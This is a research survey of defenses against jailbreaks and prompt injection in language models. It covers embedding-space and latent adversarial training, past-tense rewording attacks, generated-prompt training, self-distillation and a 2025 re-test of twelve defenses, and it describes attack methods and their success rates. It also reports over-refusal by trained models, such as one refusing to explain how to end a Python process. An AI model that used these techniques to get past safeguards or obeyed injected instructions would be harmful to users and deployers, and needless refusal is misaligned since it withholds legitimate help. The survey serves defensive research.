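The refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that," and the training set held seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The loss has the same parts as R2D2's, but its away term is the logarithm of P(harmful), which falls from −4.6 at a probability of 1% to −9.2 at 0.01% and has no lower limit. Training could therefore keep lowering this term forever while everything else got worse. In early runs the term dominated and models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues set a threshold beyond which further reductions hardly count. They also tried R2D2's version of the term but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

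A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary data. For each harmful request, it takes the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer in the model being trained, under attack, and divides them by the same odds in a frozen copy of the original model, without an attack. The loss is smallest when the logarithm of that ratio equals 1/(2β), where β is a setting. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so training aims to make the odds of refusing about 7.4 times the original odds. The loss rises again if the ratio overshoots the target, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original and refusing everything.

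### Cost compared with R2D2

To refresh one attack string, R2D2 runs five GCG steps, each with 513 evaluations and one gradient, for a total of 2,570 passes through the model. Embedding-space training runs ten rounds, each with one evaluation and one gradient, for a total of 20 passes, or 128.5 times fewer. On one processor, one weight update took 3.2 seconds with embedding-space training and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, though R2D2's batches were four times larger.

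Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's full training takes 165.6 million passes, against 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure, 299 times less computation, compares R2D2 with CAPO. The R2D2 total assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attack strings each, settings taken from the project's code, but the HarmBench paper lists 500 updates with 8 strings. If 8 is the total per update, the same formula gives about 10 million passes, and the saving is nearer 20 times for CAPO and 45 times for CAT. Either way, embedding-space training reduces the computation enough for ordinary research budgets to cover a repeated search.

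### Results on text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with two to seven billion weights on 40 harmful requests. The last column shows the share of their 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
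| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
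| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The paper labels the trained Zephyr as CAPO in its results table, but its text and list of settings point to CAT. It also gives PAIR's success against R2D2 as 40% in one place and 60% in another.)

Training on vectors that correspond to no text gave strong protection against GCG and AutoDAN on every model. Protection against PAIR varied by model. On Zephyr, CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral, it cut the rate only to 77.5%, and on Phi-3-mini it did not change the rate.

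With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote that Phi-3-mini with CAPO resisted every attack they ran, but their table shows that an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers succeeded on 17.5% of requests. They tested a published attack with "adaptive" in its name as well, which broke the original Phi-3-mini every time and never broke either trained version. But they ran it with the commands its inventors had supplied and did not adapt it to the new defense.

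Training made the models less useful, mostly in conversation. MMLU scores dropped by less than four points on every model, while MT-Bench scores dropped from 7.28 to 5.51 on Zephyr and from 6.74 to 5.81 on Mistral. The trained Zephyr answered nearly all of the 40 harmless commands but refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions with the chat template, not far below R2D2's 308. Embedding-space training reduced over-refusal compared with R2D2, but a model that did well on the 40 commands could still refuse ordinary questions.

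### Perturbing hidden layers, and adding real text

After the first step, a language model passes its vectors through dozens of layers, and an attack can change them at any point. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed doing this during training in 2024 and called it latent adversarial training. Write h for the layers before the chosen point and g for those after it:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

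In embedding-space training, h only looks up the vector for each token. Changing a later layer is appealing because two very different wordings of one request may have similar vectors by then, so a small change there might correspond to a large change in the text. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the original version of latent training as raising the loss on the wanted answer, as in image training, rather than aiming at a particular harmful one. In some cases it helped models forget triggers, which are phrases someone planted in the training data to set off bad behavior.

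Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied latent training to jailbreaks, aiming to prevent harmful output whatever the prompt. They found that models stayed more useful when the loss term on ordinary data penalized any change from the original model's predictions. CAT's term instead trains the model to reproduce the answers in a dataset, which can change its behavior even on prompts it already handled well. Yu and colleagues (2025) used a more specific perturbation during training, removing the internal feature associated with refusal.

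MixAT (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) combines embedding-space training with paraphrased harmful requests, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) explain in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. One version also adds GCG strings. A paraphrase can move far from the original wording but is rarely the worst input for the model. Gradient steps on vectors find inputs that the model handles badly, but they stay close to the wording they start from. Tamber and colleagues write that the gains from the two methods complement each other, though they often make the model less useful.

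Dékány and colleagues also scored models more strictly, counting a model as broken on a request if any of their attacks succeeded. Suppose five attacks each succeed on 10% of requests. The strict rate is 10% if they all succeed on the same requests and 50% if no two succeed on the same request. The separate rates are identical in both cases, but an attacker can try all five attacks.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) later compared three of these defenses on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate was 39% against the original model, 4% against CAT, 9% against latent training and 4% against MixAT with GCG. A newer attack with generated prompts still succeeded on most requests against all three.

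### From perturbed vectors to real prompts

Image classifiers were trained and tested on changes within the same norm ball, but embedding-space training has no such match between training and testing. Xhonneux and colleagues set the ball's radius, ε, to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's vector for most models. Two vectors of equal length that lie 10% of that length apart differ in direction by less than six degrees, so one token can fall inside another's ball only if their vectors are nearly identical. A GCG string adds new tokens and a paraphrase replaces most of the existing ones, so the training covers neither.

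The transfer of robustness from vectors to text therefore needs to be tested, and the image research gave little reason to expect it. Training against ℓ∞ changes had left networks almost defenseless against ℓ1 changes to the same pixels. By comparison, the drop in GCG's success rate on Mistral from 87.5% to 17.5% is surprisingly good.

One possible explanation is that the defense acts on the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues distinguished training that keeps a classifier's output stable under small changes to its input from training that restricts what a model may produce at all. The away and toward terms restrict what the model may produce. Many attacks try to make the model begin the same harmful answer, so lowering the probability of that answer near the original request may also lower it for some distant prompts.

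At least against GCG, the models became more robust because of the search for perturbations during training, not because they simply learned to refuse more. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned with the CAPO loss but without perturbing any vectors, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With the perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-mini.

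They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, and suggested that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could stand in for GCG. Their evidence is thin. The p-value they give, 0.0075, is what a correlation that high produces with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. GCG is also the attack most like the training attack, since both follow gradients toward a chosen harmful answer. The correlation doesn't cover PAIR, where the results were least consistent.

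The same gap appears in models where failure is easier to define. Tamber and colleagues studied models that score texts, for example to rank search results, where an attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one. They trained some models on perturbed token vectors and others on swapped tokens. Neither kind of training protected well against attacks that insert new text into a passage, and combining several kinds gave stronger protection. Scoring models don't write answers, so the comparison with chat models is indirect, but the result is consistent with PAIR's success against Mistral.

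### A radius that measures nothing in text

For image classifiers, the perturbation limit of 8/255 set the strength of the training attack and also defined an attacker that everyone could test against. In embedding space, ε only sets the strength of the training attack. Users can't submit perturbed vectors to a chat service, and nobody can read one to check whether it still represents the same request.

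Developers therefore choose ε by its effects on the model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of ε and β. Larger values of ε generally made models more robust and less useful. One model resisted GCG strongly but scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%. The ε-ball was not a natural safety boundary either. When the researchers removed the ε limit during testing, the embedding attack made every model, with or without adversarial training, begin a harmful answer. An unlimited attack should succeed, so this result ruled out one form of obfuscated gradients, but it also meant that the training had not removed the harmful answers from the models.

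Hu and colleagues later set the radius ε to infinity and limited only the number of steps, which they said left one less setting to tune. This gives up little, because ε had never described a real attacker. The step size and number of steps still limit the search. If each step moves a number by at most 0.001, ten steps can move it by at most 0.01. The number of steps then controls the strength of training, and Hu and colleagues varied it, along with the weight of the ordinary-data term, to trade robustness against helpfulness.

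With enough steps, the search would succeed against any of these models, as the unlimited attack did, so the developer has to limit it. For images, the limit can be set at changes a person can't see, but text has no equivalent threshold. The developer can choose the limit only by testing how the finished model handles real attacks and harmless requests, so the choice is only as good as the test prompts.

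## Refusals that fail on new wordings, and training on generated prompts

GCG, PAIR and TAP search for a prompt that works, which takes computation or many rounds of revision. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusal training could fail without any search. Models that refused a harmful request often answered it when someone reworded it as a question about the past.

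### Harmful requests in the past tense

The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request up to 20 times without seeing the target model's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least one answer was unsafe. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Llama 3 70B judged them again as a check. The table shows success rates as judged by GPT-4, unless the heading names Llama 3 70B.

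| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense (Llama 3 70B as judge) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
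| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG strings, did worst. GCG strings made on Vicuna worked on GPT-4o 1% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o answered more of the past-tense questions than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o, so allowing 20 tries only partly explains the 88% success rate. If every request had an independent 57% chance on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 20, so the 12% that never did must have been harder. Success rates were lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because the wording of such requests makes them recognizable in any tense.

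The size of the effect is less certain, because the two judges differ by 23 points on GPT-4o and by 42 on R2D2. A past-tense request can also be a real question about history, so rewording a request, unlike most small changes to a picture, may change the right answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that many of the "successful" answers from o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, were too general to help an attacker much. Filters in front of these two models blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

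They suggested that the future tense may have worked less well because training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about the past as harmless history. They also noted that earlier studies had found refusals carrying over from English to other languages, and guessed that a model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way internally but has to represent different tenses differently.

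### Adding past-tense examples to training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. The number of conversations ranged from about 900 in the run with the highest share of refusals to about 19,300 in the run with the lowest. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

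| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but the first model to stop it completely also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mix was a better compromise and beat Llama 3 8B on both measures. Llama 3 8B refused 19% of the harmless requests and answered 27% of the past-tense attacks.

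The test requests were new, but the same model had reworded them in the same way, so this was not a held-out attack. The result shows that developers can fix a wording once they know about it, much as image researchers could train on a known kind of image change.

### The same weakness in models from late 2025

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested tense again on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, exam cheating and election interference, and put each one into English and Hausa. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers, and human experts checked a sample of 270. These are the shares of unsafe answers in English:

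| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of requests in the present tense, 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. Past-tense requests were again the most likely to get unsafe answers, over a year after the first study.

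These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. The models answered most of the present-tense requests too, so the requests were probably milder than JailbreakBench's or the judge was stricter. A strict judge may also count an ordinary description of how students used to cheat as unsafe. On the other hand, each model got only one try at each version of a request, compared with 20 in the earlier study.

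The Hausa results also suggest that refusals don't carry over consistently between languages. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 61.7% of the present-tense requests in English but only 30.0% in Hausa, while Claude 4.5 Opus did slightly better in Hausa than in English.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues explained such failures by splitting the error in adversarial training into two parts. The quantity that training should lower is the model's average worst-case loss over all the prompts that could lead to harmful answers:

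> R = average over (x, y) from q of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a harmful answer to it, and q is the distribution of such pairs in natural language. The change δ applies to the prompt's token vectors, as in embedding-space training. Developers can't average over q, so they average over a fixed list of prompts.

The first error comes from the search for δ, since ten gradient steps may miss the worst point near a prompt. More steps or a better search would reduce it. The second error comes from the list of prompts, which may represent the language badly. If the list holds 100 requests phrased as commands, a past-tense question isn't near any of them, because it uses different words in a different order. Even a perfect search around all 100 would not find it.

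Earlier defenses for language models mainly addressed the first error. In image classifiers, training on extra photographs and generated pictures had reduced the second error, which is consistent with Schmidt's proof that robust learning needs more data. Hu and colleagues wanted to do the same for text.

### Prompts from a diffusion language model

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can answer a prompt but is badly suited to working backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can take an answer and propose prompts that might have led to it.

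Hu and colleagues built distributional adversarial training (DAT) on this. First, a diffusion model called LLaDA generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, working from the start of a harmful answer. For each request, the team kept the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful responses from the model they wanted to protect, for 1,600 in all. They then ran embedding-space training on these prompts, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior on ordinary conversations. Generating the prompts addresses the second error, and the embedding search addresses the first.

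A theorem supports the first stage. It assumes that the loss always lies between −M and M, and that the generator's prompts for a given answer differ from the real distribution by ε on average. The difference is measured as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. The average loss on generated prompts then differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Mε. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 2 on a scale that spans 20. Nobody knows the real value of ε for LLaDA.

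The theorem's guarantee is also about an average, so it is weak against an attacker who chooses the prompt. A wording that makes up one in a million prompts adds almost nothing to the average loss, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. This was less of a problem for the image version of the objective, which assumed that the attacker started from a given picture.

### Results on Llama 3 8B

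Hu and colleagues attacked several versions of Llama 3 8B with 100 requests from JailbreakBench. "Random edits" means 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled letters, capitals and symbols, and "repeated request" means 1,000 answers to the unchanged request. "Generated prompts" come from a diffusion model. An attack succeeds on a request if it gets at least one harmful answer. The last column gives the share of prompts that the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

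| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated request | Generated prompts | Any of the five | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT (embedding-space training) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
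| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts without embedding search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

(Circuit breakers retrain a model so that its internal state is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. Their training data included XSTest, so their score in the last column is not a fair comparison.)

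CAT and the version trained only on generated prompts have opposite weaknesses. CAT resisted GCG and random edits but failed on 88% of requests when attacked with generated prompts. Training only on generated prompts cut that figure to 23% but left the model open to random edits. When the attacker could try every attack, both versions failed on 88% of requests, while DAT, which combines the two training methods, failed on 36%. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

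On Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model, the rate for any attack was 18% with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT.

The quality of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate series of runs, training on 16 generated prompts per request instead of 1 cut the success rate of generated prompts against Llama from 54% to 22%. But when the 16 were the least effective of the 1,000 candidates, 61% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 54% after training on a single effective prompt per request.

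After DAT, the share of harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, and Qwen's share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. Llama also scored 46.4% after CAT, so training on generated prompts added no further over-refusal on Llama. Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, going from 63.8% to 63.9%.

DAT's lead depends on one attack. The other four succeeded about as rarely against MixAT (1% to 4%) as against DAT (0% to 8%). The gap between 77% and 36% comes from generated prompts, and DAT, unlike the other defenses, had trained on prompts made by the same method, though for different requests. Hu and colleagues gave past-tense questions and translations as their main examples of the problem, but they tested neither. The results therefore show that a model can learn to resist a much more varied kind of attack than GCG strings, at least at 8 to 14 billion weights, but not that it will resist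 the next new wording.

### The released models under a stronger attack

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, reran the five attacks on the models that Hu's team released. The rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 18% to 44% on Qwen and from 36% to 47% on Llama.

Most of the increase came from a more effective version of PAIR. Its success rate against DAT rose from 0% to 35% on Qwen and from 8% to 38% on Llama. On the original Qwen it rose from 45% to 92%, so the first version had been weak against every model. The success rate of generated prompts against DAT's Llama fell from 32% to 15%. Running a known attack properly was enough to raise the measured success rate, as it had been for many image defenses.

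### Learning to recover from a harmful opening

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argued that better prompts solve only half the problem, because training usually teaches one fixed refusal. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Training on "Sorry, I can't do that" makes the model likely to start with those words, but doesn't directly teach it what to do if it has already begun a harmful answer.

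They express this as a recovery probability, the chance that the model still refuses after a given opening. If training never evaluates the text that follows some harmful opening, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's behavior at each point can vary independently. Real networks share their weights across all points, so training on one opening will usually affect others, and a trained model may still behave well after openings that training didn't evaluate.

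Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains on the answers that the model itself writes under attack:

1. Attack the current model and keep the prompts that worked.
2. Let the model, called the student, answer those prompts.
3. Show a frozen copy, called the teacher, the plain request together with the student's answer so far, and read off which next tokens it considers likely.
4. For answers that a judge rates harmful, move the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

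The loss at each token is the sum of p × log(p/q) over possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. If the student gives 90% to continuing a harmful answer and 10% to stopping, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

If K is the expected total of these losses over the rest of an answer, the student's recovery probability differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2). That limit is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02, and once K reaches 2 the bound no longer rules out any difference. The bound is useful only if the teacher tends to recover, so for Llama the team told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

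The table compares the methods on the team's own tests. The team's XSTest scores should be compared only with each other, because its scores for the original models are higher than Hu's.

| Model | PAIR | Any of the five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 35% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD | 3% | 14% | 31.2% |
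| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 70% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 38% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD cut attack success sharply on both models, but on Qwen it also produced the worst over-refusal in the table. The trained Qwen refused 68% of harmless prompts that use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, compared with 8% for the original. When asked how to end a Python process, it called this inappropriate and then explained how to do it. A loss term on ordinary conversations limited the over-refusal. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts when the loss included that term and none when it didn't.

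The evidence from these low attack success rates has three weaknesses. The training attacks included GCG, PAIR, random edits and generated prompts, which are four of the five kinds in the test, so for those four only the requests were new. The team ran training only once for each method. They also chose the seventh round of training on Llama because it had the lowest attack success rate on the test requests, while the rates after the ninth and tenth rounds were 14% and 16%.

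Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested recovery directly by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting each model continue. The results were mixed. With eight tokens supplied, the DAT version of Qwen no longer refused explicitly and mostly looped or stopped, while the ASD version still refused part of the time. On Llama, both versions gave harmful continuations 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often, at 16% compared with 6%. DAT's broken output is useless to an attacker, but a model that falls into a loop hasn't learned to recognize that its answer is harmful.

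### Whether larger models resist new attacks better

All of these defenses were tested on small models, so developers of larger ones need to know how the results change with size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the tasks were classification tasks, such as spotting spam, because even tiny models can do them well.

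Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On movie reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Their robustness also often carried over better to a threat model absent from training.

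Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggested that it might eventually reverse, but they were extrapolating from classification tasks. All three of their attacks added tokens to the end of the input, so their results on transfer provide little evidence of how the models would handle a request in entirely different words.

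Attacks that need little computation seem to lose less of their effectiveness on larger models than attacks that need more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs, found that going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights protected models strongly against GCG but left them nearly as vulnerable to an attack that needs little computation. Past-tense rewording also needs little, at most 20 short requests to an old model. In the 2024 test, it worked more often on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

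## Twelve published language-model defenses re-tested in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published language-model defenses, adapting an attack to each one. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Two of its members, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on the re-tests of image defenses.

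### The defenses and the attacks

Only two of the twelve defenses target jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model carries them out. The user is innocent, and the attacker controls only that material.

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in different ways, so the twelve are not a random sample. They left out systems that fix a plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them would fail in most of the test cases by design. Such systems can do only a limited set of tasks. The table gives the highest attack success rate reported for each defense in the main results.

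| Defense | What it does | Success of the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers | 100% |
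| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Does the same with a different training loss | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text with a separate model | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
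| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 95% |

The attacks came from four families. The team considers gradient methods such as GCG still unreliable on text and used one only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes attack texts, and training rewards it for getting past the defense. The search attack also uses a language model, which keeps revising the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth family consisted of attacks by more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

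Nasr and colleagues followed the usual practice in cryptography and placed no tight limit on attackers' computing power, arguing that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, but this happened because language models tend to continue repetitions, not because of a weakness in the defense.

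Fixed attacks were a poor predictor of these results. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted every fixed attack in the test set, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Circuit Breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that adversarial training protects only against the attacks it includes. They reasoned that a model's internal activity during a harmful answer doesn't depend on the prompt that led to it, so a developer who disrupts that activity would not have to foresee the prompt.

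Their method trains on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original both read each text, and the training compares their activations, h′ and h, in selected layers:

> harmful text: loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))
>
> ordinary text: loss = ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the original model's activations for a harmful sentence were (3, 4). If the new model produces (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and training keeps lowering it. If it produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and training stops lowering it. The later layers then receive activations unlike those that used to lead to the harmful answer. On ordinary text, the second loss keeps the activations where they were.

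The defense did very well in its first tests. It cut the average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same tests as Mistral. MT-Bench scores barely changed. But most of the attacks already existed, and none had been designed to beat this defense.

Zou and colleagues included an attack that changes token vectors without any limit, and it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. These low rates should have looked suspicious, because on images the failure of an unlimited attack is one of the listed signs of obfuscated gradients. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) noticed this within weeks, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They replaced the optimizer and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised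 the rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also generated 20 answers during each attack and counted a success if any was harmful, both rates reached 100%, still without any tuning.

This proved that the original test had been too weak, but it was weak evidence about text attacks, because the same method also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, and chat service users can't submit altered vectors. Both papers called the threat model unrealistically strong, at least for models whose weights are secret.

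Nasr and colleagues supplied the missing evidence on ordinary-text attacks, using reinforcement learning to succeed on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Hu's generated prompts had succeeded on 92% of a different set of requests to the same Llama model, so the defense's failure doesn't depend on one attack.

### StruQ and Meta-SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old database security flaw. If a program sends a command and a user's data to the database as one string, the database can run part of the data as a command. The standard fix is to send them separately.

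In StruQ, a program puts the request and the data into separate sections marked by reserved tokens, and strips those tokens from the data so that nobody can fake a boundary. Developers then fine-tune the model to answer only the request, using examples with an extra instruction in the data section. StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%. On Llama, it cut the success rate of TAP from 97% to 9% and that of GCG from 97% to 58%. Its developers said it was not yet fully secure.

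In the re-test, the reinforcement-learning attacker made the model produce a chosen phrase in every case. Most of its successful attacks imitated higher-ranking instructions, a tactic that StruQ's training was supposed to defeat. The result is less surprising than some others in the study because GCG had already succeeded 58% of the time in the original paper.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) came from some of the same researchers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 examples, each pairing an input that contains an injected instruction with two answers. The preferred answer is the model's response to the input without the injection, and the rejected one is its response to the injected instruction. The injections follow a fixed recipe in which 90% of the examples place an unrelated instruction at the start or end of the data and the other 10% imitate a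 new turn in the conversation.

When every injection was at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. It then completed 15.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84.5% when the positions varied. AgentDojo tests models that use tools such as email and calendars. Its fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 14.7% against the original Llama.

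Nasr and colleagues selected 80 AgentDojo cases and found that a fixed attack succeeded against the trained model in 5% of them, while the search attack succeeded in 96%. The search attack succeeded in all 80 cases against the original Llama, so by this measure the training gave almost no protection.

### Detectors, and people against programs

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, PIGuard was the only detector that kept the search attack's success rate well below 90%, at 71%. However, Gemini completed only 39% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, so part of the extra resistance may come from blocking too much.

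The search attack and the human competitors both attempted 29 combinations of test case, model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison is uneven because the human figure pools everyone who tried a case, sometimes hundreds of people, whereas the search ran once per case. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The results therefore favor a large crowd over a single automated run, but they are weak evidence about whether one skilled person beats a program.

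Image research differs in that simple programs such as PGD find adversarial examples far better than any person could. An image defense that survives a well-fitted automated attack has therefore probably faced the strongest attack available, while a text defense that survives one may still fail against human attackers in a competition.

### What the success rates leave out

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, and they state that they did not set out to measure how hard it was. Their query counts still suggest that some defenses slowed the attacker down, which might be useful to a company that watches for repeated suspicious requests. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find a first working attack on the original Llama and 37 on Meta-SecAlign. With GPT-5 Mini, adding MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. These medians exclude cases where the search never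 succeeded, and they count queries rather than money or time.

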